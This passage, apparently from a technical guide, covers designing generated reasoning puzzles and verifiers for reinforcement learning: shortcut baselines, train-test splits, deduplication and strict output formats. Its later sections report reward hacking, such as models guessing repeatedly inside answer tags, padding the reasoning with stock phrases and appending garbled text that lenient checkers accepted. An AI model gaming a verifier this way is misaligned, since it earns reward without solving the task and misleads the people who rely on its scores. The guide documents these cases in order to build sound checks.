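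### A ladder of baselines

It makes sense to start with the simplest program and work up.

| Baseline | Example | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random valid answer | Fill each Sudoku row with its missing digits in any order | Few possible answers, or a lenient checker |
| Greedy rule | In a maze, always step toward the goal | Instances that need no planning |
| Solver that sees part of the prompt | Read the question but not the facts | Wording that gives away the answer |
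| Small classifier on surface counts | Predict the answer from the number of rules | An uneven distribution |
| Exact solver with easy rules only | Fill only Sudoku cells with one possible digit | Puzzles easier than their label |

The baseline for judging models is the score of random answers that have the right format and use only allowed values. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tests models with questions about Petri nets, which are diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. Random guessing scores about 25% overall, and several models score within a point of that on the hardest tier.

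Random answers also expose lenient checkers. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) graded two Qwen models' answers to zebra puzzles with a checker that tested only the format and the allowed values, so a random answer that met those requirements would pass. Of the answers the checker accepted, 73.0% from one model and 77.5% from the other were wrong.

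### Is the graph connected?

Take random graphs with 100 points, where each of the 4,950 possible edges is present with probability p. Near the point where connected graphs become common, a disconnected graph nearly always has an isolated point, one with no edges. The expected number of isolated points is n(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of points, and this gives a good approximation:

chance that the graph is connected ≈ exp(−n(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹)

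The expected number of isolated points falls to about 1 when p is ln(n)/n, or 4.6% for 100 points. Around this threshold, the answer changes quickly from almost always "no" to almost always "yes".

| p | Average number of edges | Expected isolated points | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 149 | 4.9 | under 1% |
| 4% | 198 | 1.8 | 17% |
| 5% | 248 | 0.6 | 54% |
| 6% | 297 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 8% | 396 | 0.03 | 97% |
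| 10% | 495 | 0.003 | 99.7% |

Suppose a generator draws p evenly from 0 to 10%. About 49% of the graphs are connected, so the answers are balanced. But a program that outputs "yes" whenever a graph has at least 240 edges is right about 91% of the time. When p is below 3% or above 8%, which covers half the graphs, it is right more than 99% of the time.

A wider range of p makes the shortcut more accurate. If p goes up to 50% and the generator discards surplus connected graphs until the answers are balanced, the best cutoff is about 330 edges and the program is right about 97% of the time.

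If every graph has 240 edges, a number at which "yes" and "no" are about equally likely, edge count no longer helps predict the answer, but another simple rule is even more accurate. A program that says "no" if some point never appears in the list of edges, and "yes" otherwise, is right more than 99% of the time, because very few disconnected graphs of this kind lack an isolated point. To defeat this rule, the generator has to include disconnected graphs in which every point has an edge.

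LogicPuzzleRL's graph task has the same weakness, because its generator produces sparse and dense graphs as well as those near the threshold. Wong and colleagues mention no heuristic baseline in their description of the data. The reward includes credit for correct intermediate steps, which may discourage guessing the answer. Training on this task alone raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 44.51% to 45.26%, but a gain this small doesn't show whether the model learned to trace paths.

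Models can learn this kind of shortcut. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers, very small versions of the architecture behind language models, to decide whether a path joined each pair of points in random graphs with 20 points. The model got almost every new random graph completely right, but almost none of the graphs made of two separate chains or of two separate groups with an edge between every pair of points in the same group. The researchers trace the failure to a rule that predicts a path whenever both points have many edges.

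According to their analysis, training on graphs that were too hard for the model encouraged the shortcut. A two-layer model can follow paths of up to nine steps. When the shortest path is longer, the model can't follow it, but the edge-counting rule can still give the right answer, so training reinforces the rule. After the researchers removed training graphs with such long paths, the model also generalised to the separate chains and groups. This is direct evidence that the choice of instances changes what a model learns. However, like BERT in the earlier experiments, these models learned from labelled answers and wrote out no reasoning.

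### Reading only part of the prompt

Partial-input baselines became popular in natural language inference, where a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to decide this, but *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) recounts how several teams in 2018 trained classifiers only on hypotheses and beat chance on standard datasets. Word choice is part of the reason. In the data that *UNMASK* (2026) examined, about 32% of the examples had a negation word in the hypothesis, and 53% of those were contradictions.

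*JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on logic questions without their premises. Accuracy was 52.1% on LogiQA 2.0, where chance is 25%, and 40.0% on FOLIO, where chance is 33.3%. Some of the accuracy above chance may come from world knowledge rather than clues in the wording.

Their own puzzles come from a generator that fills logical templates with unrelated everyday sentences, so world knowledge helps much less. Each puzzle gives some premises and asks whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. A classifier given only the statement scored 63.2%, compared with 35.0% for always giving the most common answer.

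A simple rule that also used the premises did better. It answered "uncertain" if the statement didn't appear in the premises, and otherwise used negation phrases to choose between "true" and "false". It scored 71.8%, higher than six of the ten models tested.

Chen and colleagues found two causes in the generator. It took true and false statements from the argument's conclusion but uncertain ones from outside the argument, so the longest run of words shared with the premises averaged more than 10 for true and false statements but only 2.5 for uncertain ones. The generator also wrapped nearly all true and false statements, but only 37.9% of uncertain ones, in a phrase such as "The claim that … holds true". Drawing uncertain statements from the premises would fix only the first fault.

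These faults affected how the statements were chosen and worded, not the logic. The stored answer was right for 99.6% of the 7,000 puzzles that Chen and colleagues checked with truth tables, so a second solver would have found very little wrong.

### Classifiers on surface counts

Koussios and colleagues tested their own generator with linear classifiers whose features included the numbers of places, connections and tokens. On the six tasks, accuracy ranged from 4.8 points below a trivial baseline to 4.0 points above it. With about 600 questions in each yes-or-no task, differences of this size could easily be chance, so there is no clear sign of a shortcut based on these counts.

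A linear classifier can miss clues that depend on a combination of features. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees that can detect such combinations. The paper also warns about features that accidentally contain the answer. To check for this, the developer can shuffle the test questions' answers and confirm that no feature values change.

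*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that if a classifier succeeds, the data contain a clue, but models may not be using it. Zhang and colleagues tested whether BERT was using the number of rules in their logic problems. BERT scored 95.5% on six-step problems from its training distribution but 88.3% on problems from the same generator after they had balanced the answers for each number of rules. The drop indicates that BERT had been using the rule count.

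*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.416 between the number of rules and the answer in another set of generated problems. To offset this, the paper adds altered problems with the opposite correlation. It acknowledges that a model could still learn to tell the original problems from the altered ones and use a different shortcut for each.

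### Solvers limited to easy rules

A puzzle can have a large search space and still need only simple deductions. For example, two basic rules are enough to solve 93% of Williams's Sudokus. Running a solver restricted to such rules shows whether puzzles labelled as hard need anything more.

*ClassicLogic* (Shahid and Rothe, 2026) uses a limited solver while generating Sudokus and three similar kinds of puzzle. It organises strategies into levels. A basic step is to cross out a digit elsewhere in its row, column and box. The "naked pair" strategy builds on this step. If two cells in a row can hold only 2 or 8, no other cell in that row can hold either digit.

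The generator removes clues while checking that the solution stays unique. It also requires that a solver limited to strategies up to the chosen level can reach that solution. This limits how advanced the required strategies can be but sets no minimum. The solver for hard puzzles can also use basic steps, so a puzzle that needs only basic steps can pass as hard. Shahid and Rothe describe their hard puzzles as guaranteed to require advanced strategies, but the printed algorithm doesn't check this. A generator could check by running the solver again with only the easier strategies and rejecting any puzzle it solves.

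They tested their difficulty levels on 99 Sudokus, with 33 at each level. A heuristic solver that used their list of strategies applied an average of 5.4 strategies on easy puzzles, 12.8 on moderate ones and 24.7 on hard ones. A general constraint solver that didn't use the list averaged 2.1, 15.8 and 75.6 milliseconds, respectively.

Shahid and Rothe report a rank correlation of 0.98 between difficulty level and the second solver's time. But with three equal groups, the correlation can't exceed about 0.94 unless many of the times are tied, so the figure is doubtful. The averages still support the ordering of the levels, but they don't show that any particular hard puzzle needs an advanced strategy, since a general solver can take longer on a puzzle for other reasons.

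### Why a failed heuristic proves little

If a heuristic scores no better than chance, that rules out only the clues it can use. In the example where every graph has 240 edges, a classifier that sees only the numbers of points and edges would score no better than chance, even though the missing-point rule solves nearly every instance.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) uses a planted clue to demonstrate the problem. It adds one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, chosen so that the pair reveals the answer but neither does alone. In the most extreme version, classifiers given only the premise or only the hypothesis can't beat chance, while a model given both can get every answer right without any reasoning.

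Generators can create such clues by accident. For example, a program might list the facts in one order for "yes" instances and in another for "no" instances. Counting the facts would not detect this difference, but a model could learn it. Shuffling the facts and renaming the objects at random removes this type of clue. Koussios and colleagues randomly rename the objects in their Petri nets.

### When a cheap rule is sound reasoning

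Some simple rules are correct in only one direction. A graph with an isolated point is disconnected, and a careful person would check for this first, but a graph without isolated points may also be disconnected. The rule for Chen and colleagues' puzzles has the same limitation. If a simple statement never appears in a consistent set of premises, they can't settle whether it is true, but a statement that does appear may be uncertain too.

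The designer can tell a sound rule from a shortcut by looking for an instance that the task allows but the rule gets wrong. The missing-point rule fails on graphs made of two separate chains of points, so the generator should produce graphs like these. If a rule is right on every instance the task allows, it is a valid method and a model that uses it should be rewarded.

The task may still fail to measure what the designer wanted. *SokoBench* (2026) points out that repeating a simple pattern solves the Tower of Hanoi at any size, whereas no such pattern solves Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. A model that applies the Hanoi pattern is reasoning correctly, but a large Hanoi puzzle mostly tests whether it can carry out a long procedure without mistakes. A designer who wants to test planning should choose a different puzzle.

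### Discard, reweight or report

When a heuristic exposes a real shortcut, the developer can discard instances, change their weights or keep them and report the heuristic's score.

Discarding everything the heuristic solves is risky when there are only two possible answers. If a set contains only graphs that the edge-count rule gets wrong, a model can score 100% by reversing the rule. Keeping equal numbers of connected and disconnected graphs at each edge count is safer. In the example where p goes up to 10%, this keeps only about 19% of the graphs, so 10,000 balanced instances take about 54,000 draws. The missing-point rule would still be right on about 99% of the balanced instances.

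Adversarial filtering automatically selects which instances to discard. *WinoGrande* (2019), a dataset of questions about what pronouns refer to, introduced AFLite. A language model first converts each instance into a list of numbers. AFLite then trains simple classifiers on random subsets of the data and removes the instances that they tend to predict correctly. *WinoGrande* used 6,000 of its 53,000 instances to prepare the language model and then discarded them, leaving 47,000 to filter. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) repeated the classification 20 times and dropped instances that the classifiers got right more than 80% of the time.

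*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) reports that AFLite can remove examples with clues that nobody had identified beforehand. But the filter can't distinguish an instance with an accidental clue from one that is easy for a good reason, and its choices depend on the language model used to represent the examples. It also leaves the generator unchanged, so every new batch needs filtering. If the developer can find the code that introduces a clue, correcting that code is better than filtering.

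Reweighting can instead give more influence to the instances the heuristic gets wrong. In the graph example, giving these instances half the total weight makes 10,000 graphs about as informative as 3,400 equally weighted ones. If the heuristic is always right, reweighting cannot help, so the generator has to produce new kinds of instances.

Reporting the heuristic's score takes the least work and is often enough for a test. It doesn't help with training, because the shortcut still earns the same reward. Chen and colleagues also scored each model on the puzzles where their rule was wrong. GPT-5.5 fell from 88.8% to 83.2% and Llama3-70B from 64.6% to 49.1%, so the gap between them grew from 24 points to 34.

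These drops don't prove that the models used the rule. Most of the puzzles the rule got wrong had "true" or "false" as the answer, and every model was less accurate on "true" and "false" puzzles than on "uncertain" ones. Five of the ten models were more accurate on the puzzles the rule got wrong than on "true" and "false" puzzles as a whole.

Scoring a model only on the instances the heuristic fails also leaves out the model's errors on the other instances. Suppose a heuristic solves 80 of 100 instances and a model solves 82. The model may have solved 12 of the 20 that the heuristic missed and failed 10 that the heuristic solved. *Auditing Failure Attribution* therefore reports these losses alongside the gains.

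## Held-out seeds, held-out parameters and duplicate removal

The shortcuts in the previous section work on instances a model has never seen. A model can also earn a reward by remembering an answer, if the instance matches one from its training. Developers guard against this by testing the model on things they kept out of training, such as some of the generator's seeds or settings, or whole tasks.

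### Six kinds of split

The table lists the usual choices, roughly from weakest to strongest. A template is the fixed wording and construction procedure that a generator fills with random choices. A task family is a group of tasks with the same rules and goal, such as all Sudokus.

| Kept out of training | What a good test score rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Some seeds | Very little, if the generator has few possible instances | Recall of identical instances |
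| Exact duplicates of test instances | Recall of an identical prompt | Recall of the same problem with other names |
| Duplicates up to renaming or symmetry | Recall of a disguised copy | A method that works only at the trained sizes |
| Some parameter ranges | A method tied to the trained sizes | A shortcut present at every size |
| Some templates | Dependence on one wording or construction | Skill limited to this kind of puzzle |
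| Some task families | Skill limited to the trained tasks | Better formatting, or close relatives of the test tasks in training |

The order is only rough, because each split tests one kind of novelty. For example, if the test on an unseen family uses only small instances, a good score is not evidence that the model can solve large ones.

A held-out test also has the faults of the generator and verifier it uses. For example, the verifier in Egashira and colleagues' experiments that accepted any response containing "python" would have given nearly full marks on new sums to a model that could hardly solve any. New problems from the training generator also contain its shortcuts, which is why BERT did well on such problems but poorly on six-step problems from a different generator.

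### How often a generator repeats itself

Reasoning Gym can't make every instance unique in every task, although Stojanovski and colleagues write that it removes concerns about memorization by ensuring that no two generated instances are identical. In one of their experiments, a model learns to spell words backward, starting with three-letter words. There are only 26³ = 17,576 three-letter strings, and far fewer are words, so a long enough run must repeat some. Even if every string were an equally likely word, a repeat would be more likely than not after about 160 draws.

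A new seed gives a new sequence of random choices, but it can still produce a problem that another seed already produced. Some ways of using seeds make these duplicates much more common. For example, if a generator seeds problem number i with the dataset's seed plus i, two datasets of 1,000 problems with the seeds 42 and 43 will have 999 problems in common.

If a generator has M equally likely instances and training uses n independent draws, the chance that a particular test instance never came up is (1 − 1/M)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−n/M). The expected share of test instances that the model has already seen is therefore

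1 − exp(−n/M)

With 10,000 possible instances and 5,000 training draws, the overlap is 39%. A model that has memorized all the overlapping instances and solves 20% of the rest would score 51%. When some instances are more likely than others, the overlap is usually larger, at least until the number of draws far exceeds M.

Easy settings are the most likely to produce duplicates. One task by Zeng and colleagues shows a random ordering of the numbers from 1 to N and asks a counting question about it. N is 3 at difficulty level 0, which allows only six orderings, and rises by one with each level.

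| Difficulty level | Possible instances | Share seen after 1,000 training draws at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 100% |
| 2 | 120 | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 720 | 75% |
| 4 | 5,040 | 18% |
| 5 | 40,320 | 2.4% |

Their training starts every task at level 0 and adds a harder level once the model gets 90% of its attempts right at the current top level. On this task, a model could pass level 0 by learning six answers.

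Large counts need checking as well. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that each BeyondBench task has more than 10¹⁵ instances, so a given test instance has less than a one in 1,000 chance of appearing among 10¹² training instances. But they count combinations of parameters and seeds, and different combinations can produce the same problem. For Tower of Hanoi, they get more than 10¹⁸ instances from 3 to 12 disks, random starting positions and peg labels from 26 characters. With three pegs, one letter per peg and the usual goal of gathering all the disks on one peg, those choices give only about 4 × 10¹⁰. If problems that differ only in their labels count as the same, about 400,000 remain.

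Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their argument covers only memorization of exact instances. They count learning a general strategy from similar problems as genuine learning, which is what they want to measure. That is reasonable when the strategy solves the task, but a model can also learn a shortcut from similar problems.

### Recognising a problem in disguise

To find disguised copies, a developer converts each instance to a canonical form, a standard version that is the same for all copies. In the earlier puzzle about Zoey and Oliver, replacing Zoey with 0 and Oliver with 1 gives:

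- Person 0: 1 is not a knight.
- Person 1: 1 is a knight if and only if 0 is a knave.

In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) store their knights-and-knaves puzzles with numbers in place of the characters' names, and add names and phrasing afterwards. Puzzles that differ only in their names have the same stored version, so comparing stored versions would catch renamed copies.

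It would miss a copy in which Oliver speaks first, because he would then be person 0. The program can catch such copies by trying every numbering, writing out the puzzle each time and keeping the version that comes first alphabetically. It should also sort the parts of "and", "or" and "if and only if" statements, since their order doesn't change the meaning.

Treating logically equivalent puzzles as duplicates removes even more. With two characters there are four possible cases, and a statement is true or false in each, so only 2⁴ = 16 statements differ in logic. That makes 256 pairs of statements, of which 108 have exactly one solution. If puzzles that differ only by swapping the two characters count as the same, 57 remain. Xie, Huang and colleagues generated 350 two-person puzzles for training, validation and testing, so many must share their logic even though the training and test puzzles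 don't overlap. They used only 200 two-person puzzles for training because so few were available. They estimate that there are about 10²⁴ eight-person puzzles.

Whether logically equivalent puzzles are duplicates depends on the purpose of the task. "Oliver is a knave" and a long compound statement can have the same truth table, but the compound statement takes more work to understand. A designer who wants to test understanding of complex statements should keep both.

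Sudoku has many more symmetries. Renaming the digits, swapping rows within a band of three, swapping whole bands, doing the same with columns, and reflecting the grid along its diagonal all preserve the logic. Together they allow 9! × 6⁸ × 2 transformations, so one puzzle can have about 1.2 trillion copies. In the benchmark that Williams studied, the 3,500 puzzles with 17 to 23 clues were rearranged in this way from an original collection, some with extra clues. If a model was trained on that collection, its training data might contain many of these puzzles in another form, and a search for identical grids would not find them.

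Zeng and colleagues' Sudoku generator is a more extreme case. For each grid size, it takes the same solved grid, applies random symmetries and then blanks out cells. Exact duplicates are very unlikely at full size, but all the solutions for that size share any regularity in the original grid. In the simplest solved grid, for instance, each row is a shifted copy of the first, and the same three digits appear side by side in all three boxes of a band. A model could learn to fill cells from this pattern and answer correctly on every new seed. Testing it on Sudokus from another generator would reveal this.

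### The cost of canonical forms

An eight-person logic puzzle has 40,320 numberings, few enough for a program to try them all. For Sudoku, a program can rename the digits in order of first appearance after each rearrangement, which reduces the number of cases to try from 1.2 trillion to about 3.4 million. If each takes a microsecond, a million puzzles would take 39 days on one processor. The program can avoid most of this work by abandoning a rearrangement as soon as its first few characters are worse than those of the best version so far.

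An option that takes less compute is to compare fingerprints that are identical for all copies of a problem, but sometimes also for different problems. For a graph, the fingerprint could be the sorted list of how many edges each point has. Discarding every training instance whose fingerprint matches that of a test instance removes all the copies, along with some instances that were not copies. This works well if the generator can easily produce replacements.

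Storage is rarely a problem, because the developer can keep just a 16-byte hash of each instance, a short code computed from its canonical form. At that size, 100 million instances take 1.6 gigabytes. The hash can also decide the split. For example, the generator could send an instance to the test set if its hash ends in 0 and to the training set otherwise. All copies of a problem have the same hash, so they go to the same set whatever the seed, and the developer doesn't have to store the training set.

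### What a model remembers

Xie, Huang and colleagues measured memorization by changing one statement, or one part of a statement, in a puzzle the model had solved. The new puzzle has a different, unique solution and is about as hard. Their memorization score is

(puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after the change) / all puzzles

If a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles and still solves 50 of those after the change, the score is 0.4. Testing on such pairs can also reveal other kinds of inconsistency, which a later section covers.

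The experiments used supervised training, without a reward, to fine-tune Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini to reproduce correct answers, with or without worked solutions. For most puzzle sizes, the training set contained 1,000 puzzles, and Llama3-8B saw each one 50 times while GPT-4o-mini saw each one five times. GPT-4o-mini solved nearly all its training puzzles at some of the smaller sizes. On eight-person training puzzles, memorization scores reached about 50%.

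Changing only the wording, for example by using unusual names or reordering the statements, lowered scores, but the models could often still answer rephrased versions of puzzles they had memorized. This is direct evidence for comparing canonical forms, because removing only identical prompts would leave those rephrased copies in the test.

The models also learned to solve new puzzles. After training on the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, without reasoning steps, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. A random guess would be right once in 256 attempts. As training continued, the memorization score rose, even though the models failed a smaller share of their solved training puzzles after those puzzles were changed. The score is that share multiplied by accuracy on the training puzzles, so it can rise when accuracy improves. A model that solves 40% of its training puzzles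 and fails 60% of those after a change scores 0.24, while one that solves all of them and fails 40% after a change scores 0.40.

A high training score is therefore poor evidence of reasoning, but a model that shows signs of memorization may also have learned something else. Measuring what else it has learned requires testing it on problems it could not have memorized.

*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao et al.) used the same memorization score to compare reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the model's own correct responses. Fine-tuning raised the score quickly but improved performance on new puzzles only slightly. Reinforcement learning gave higher test accuracy with little or no increase in memorization. The comparison covered one model and one type of puzzle, so it doesn't show that repeated instances are harmless in RLVR.

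### Larger puzzles than in training

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues also tested unseen puzzle sizes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people, and tested it on puzzles with two to eight.

| People | In training? | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 49% | 99% |
| 3 | Yes | 40% | 99% |
| 5 | Yes | 11% | 92% |
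| 6 | Yes | 6% | 91% |
| 7 | Yes | 2% | 80% |
| 8 | No | 1% | 67% |

The paper reports a 48-point gain on eight-person puzzles, but the scores in the same table give a gain of 66 points. The model can't have memorized a meaningful share of 10²⁴ puzzles, so it must have learned something that works on puzzles with one more person than those it was trained on. We can't tell from this result whether it would also work with 12 or 20 people.

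Splits like this are often criticized for mixing novelty with difficulty. Eight-person puzzles are both new to the model and harder, so either could lower the score. The score dropped 13 points from seven to eight people, close to the 11-point drop from six to seven, where both sizes were in training. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from the added difficulty.

A designer can separate novelty from difficulty more cleanly by leaving out a size in the middle. If the model trains on puzzles with three, four, six and seven people, five-person puzzles are new but not unusually hard. Accuracy well below what the neighbouring sizes suggest would point to trouble with novelty. The designer can also train a second model with five-person puzzles included and compare the two models on them. Either way, the designer has to reserve the sizes before training. This matters most when difficulty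 adapts to the model, because nobody knows in advance how high it will go. In Zeng and colleagues' runs on 256 tasks, the highest level reached after 400 steps ranged from 0 to 12 across tasks.

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested unseen difficulty levels on a wider range of mathematics in *OMEGA*, a benchmark with 40 templates, from arithmetic to logic puzzles. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems from the two lowest levels and tested it on harder ones. On zebra puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points at the trained levels and by 53 points on harder puzzles, from about 30%. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points.

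On greatest common divisors, the same training raised accuracy at level 3 only from 6% to 10%. Adding levels 3 and 4 to the training data left accuracy at level 5 unchanged at 3%. Sun and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may be unable to take the model beyond its base abilities there. But the level depends on the size of the answer, so the obstacle could be long arithmetic rather than a failure to generalise. Training directly on level 5 would help distinguish these two explanations.

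### New combinations and new methods

A parameter split doesn't change the method needed, so a model can pass it by applying the same procedure to larger inputs. Sun and colleagues therefore built two other kinds of test.

One kind of test combines skills that the model learned separately. For example, the model trains on finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and on finding the roots of polynomials, and the test asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Training greatly improved some of the separate skills, including one task about rotated polygons that gained almost 70 points. Most combined problems gained about 6 points or less, and the polynomial example gained nothing. The two best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points. Replacing either skill with a related one reduced those gains.

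The other kind keeps the type of problem but makes the familiar method useless. In training, the model solves cubic equations with rational roots, which it can find by trying a limited list of fractions. The test includes

x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0

This has no rational roots, so the list doesn't help. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns it into a quadratic equation in t⁵, which is easy to solve. After training, accuracy on problems like this stayed near zero in most categories. In the matrix-rank category, training raised accuracy on familiar problems by 56 points but lowered accuracy on unfamiliar ones by 30 points, from 70%. An ordinary held-out test would have shown only the improvement.

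These results limit what a good score on new seeds or sizes can show, but they don't prove that reinforcement learning never teaches new methods. Each training set had only 1,000 problems, and the models had about 7 billion parameters. Some test problems also require knowledge that the training problems didn't, so a low score might reflect a missing fact rather than rigid reasoning.

### Unseen task families

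Stojanovski and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on several tasks from one category and tested it on another task from the same category. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 16.7% in algebra and from 40.3% to 42.3% in cognition. Each test had 50 problems, so the gain in cognition amounts to about one problem per run.

Some gains across categories were much larger. Training on algorithmic tasks raised geometry accuracy from 0.8% to 23.2%. With a baseline so close to zero, part of the gain could come from better formatting, because a correct answer that the verifier can't parse also scores zero. Training a second model only to follow the output format would show how much.

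Zeng and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind. They randomly set aside 50 of their 400 tasks and generated 50 problems from each. From the remaining tasks they built training sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 tasks, each containing the smaller ones. They trained four models on each set with the same training setup. For all four, training on more tasks gave higher accuracy on the unseen tasks. Even a single task can supply far more problems than a training run uses, so the improvement came from the variety of tasks and not from the amount of data.

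Some of the unseen tasks have close relatives in training, however. The test tasks include SkyscraperPuzzle, CountdownClose and MinimumSpanningTree. The set of 256 training tasks includes SkyscraperSumPuzzle, CountdownEqual and MinimumSpanningTreeCounting, while the set of 16 contains none of these. Moving from 16 tasks to 256 added relatives of the test tasks as well as variety. To separate the two effects, a designer can group related tasks before the split and put each group entirely in training or entirely in test. Zeng and colleagues still went further than an earlier study of the same question, which they note did not guarantee that its test tasks were unseen.

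External benchmarks reduce this problem because other people wrote them. After training on Reasoning Gym's mathematical tasks, the Qwen model gained 9.7 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, while a Llama model of similar size gained only 1.1. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, both gained 0.5 points, less than half the standard error. Transfer depends on the model, so one successful run is weak evidence that a task teaches a general skill.

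### Published code and secret seeds

Publishing a generator with its test seeds lets anyone reproduce the test, but it also lets anyone train on it, deliberately or by accident. Keeping the seeds secret prevents this only if they are long and random enough to be hard to guess. If a seed is a number below 10,000, someone with the code and one test prompt can try every value until the generator reproduces that prompt.

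A secret seed doesn't stop people from training on millions of other instances from the same generator. Their models may then score higher than models that weren't trained on the task, so the scores are accurate but no longer comparable as measures of general reasoning. Keeping some templates or whole tasks private is a stronger defence, but outsiders can't inspect them for bugs. Public held-out tasks also lose their value once somebody trains on them. Zeng and colleagues trained their final models on all 400 tasks, including the 50 they had previously set aside, so they had to evaluate those models on other benchmarks.

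Generating a new test for each evaluation keeps models from benefiting from having memorized old ones, but it makes results harder to compare because some of the difference between two models' scores will be luck. With 500 instances and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of a score is about 1.8 percentage points. Running both models on the same new instances removes much of this noise, if the older model is still available.

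A developer can also keep the seed secret only until the evaluation is over. Beforehand, the developer publishes a hash of the seed, which commits them to the seed without revealing it. Afterwards, they publish the seed, the exact version of the code and the instances. Others can then confirm that nobody chose the seed to favour a particular model, and can check the test for errors. Publishing the instances matters because later changes to the code or its libraries can make the same seed produce different problems.

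## Strict output formats

A strict output format is supposed to prevent two scoring errors. The verifier can give a correct solution to a new instance a score of 0 because it can't find the answer, or give a wrong one a score of 1 because it parses the response too leniently. Studies disagree about whether strictness helps training, partly because researchers use "format" to mean three different things.

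### Three meanings of "format"

The accepted language is the set of strings that the checker counts as a particular answer. For a problem that asks how many legs two sheep and two dogs have, it might contain only "16", or also "16 legs", "16.0" and "sixteen". The extraction rule determines which part of the response the checker reads, such as the last number or the text between two answer tags. A format reward adds points for following a template or subtracts them for breaking it, whether or not the answer is right.

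A designer can omit the format reward and still require a strict answer format. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen base models, which have had no training in following instructions, without any format reward. But their code read the answer only from between answer tags, so a correct answer anywhere else scored 0.

### Extra text and extra guesses

Reasoning Gym's default scoring function, which individual tasks can replace, gives an exact match a score of 1. If the reference answer appears inside a longer answer, the score is the reference's length divided by the answer's length. When the reference is "16", the seven-character answer "16 legs" scores 2/7, or about 0.29. Listing every number from 1 to 100 scores less than 0.01, so that trick no longer works. But the wrong answers "116" and "160" also contain "16", and both score 0.67. If one of them were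 in the same group as "16 legs", training would favour the wrong answer.

The fix is to convert the entire extracted answer to the expected type, here a whole number, and compare values. "116" then scores 0, and the designer can decide whether to remove units before converting "16 legs".

The extraction rule controls how many guesses a model gets. For example, a truth-teller puzzle with two people has four possible answers. If the checker accepts a response in which any pair of answer tags holds the right answer, a model can write all four and always pass. The checker can limit the model to one guess by reading only the last pair or by rejecting responses with more than one pair. Only the first option lets the model correct an answer it has already put in tags.

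Neither rule helps if the checker only searches between the tags for "Oliver is a knight", because the same answer might also contain "Oliver is a knave". The checker has to account for everything between the tags.

Extraction can also cause false negatives. A rule that takes the last number in the response would extract 4 from "There are 16 legs on the 4 animals".

### What strict templates prevent

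Xie and colleagues found many such problems while developing the reward for *Logic-RL*. Under their early rules, the model sometimes skipped the thinking section, put its reasoning inside the answer tags, or guessed repeatedly. It also added irrelevant text, returned to thinking after answering, and filled the thinking section with a copy of the question or the phrase "thinking process here". They also list correct answers that the code couldn't extract, which are false negatives rather than cheating.

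The final rule requires each tag to appear exactly once and in the right order. A response gets 1 point for following the format and −1 for breaking it. A correct answer scores 2, a wrong one −1.5, and a missing or unreadable one −2. In the right format, a correct answer therefore totals 3 and a wrong one −0.5.

Xie and colleagues call the result nearly unhackable, but they did not train a comparison model under looser rules, so their account is evidence of what can go wrong, not of how much strictness improved learning. Some of the faults are also more serious than others. A model that guesses repeatedly can earn a reward without solving the puzzle, while one that skips the thinking section still has to get the answer right. Xie and colleagues say that the thinking section must contain genuine reasoning, but they enforce the format with regular expressions, which match patterns in text.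 These can catch an empty section or a stock phrase, but they can't be used to check whether the reasoning supports the answer.

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared a loose template with a strict one while training a 104-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The loose template only required the model to put its reasoning between thinking tags before answering. The strict one also required it to put its answer between answer tags and stop immediately afterwards. With the loose template, responses quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat. The researchers read the responses and found that the model was adding endless garbled text after its answer, which the strict template prevented.

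The training algorithm probably contributed, because in the first stage it sums the update over all tokens in a response, which gives long rewarded responses more influence. The loose template also did not require the model to stop after the answer. The comparison changed two things at once, but the requirement to stop is the more likely cause of the improvement because it directly rules out text after the answer.

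Removing a format reward can also do harm. In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with 13 prompt templates. Some required thinking and answer tags, some a separate section in which the model checks its work, and some ordinary step-by-step reasoning. For templates with tags, the model received part of the format reward for each required tag that appeared exactly once, in any order.

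Accuracy kept improving for more than 2,000 steps with these rewards. Without them, the model largely ignored the templates and wrote in its usual style, and training collapsed after about 1,500 steps. Both runs used the same accuracy reward, so the format rewards caused the difference. But their main effect was to keep the model writing in varied formats, and that variety may have stabilised training, so the result doesn't show that a single fixed template needs a reward.

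### How a small bonus can dominate

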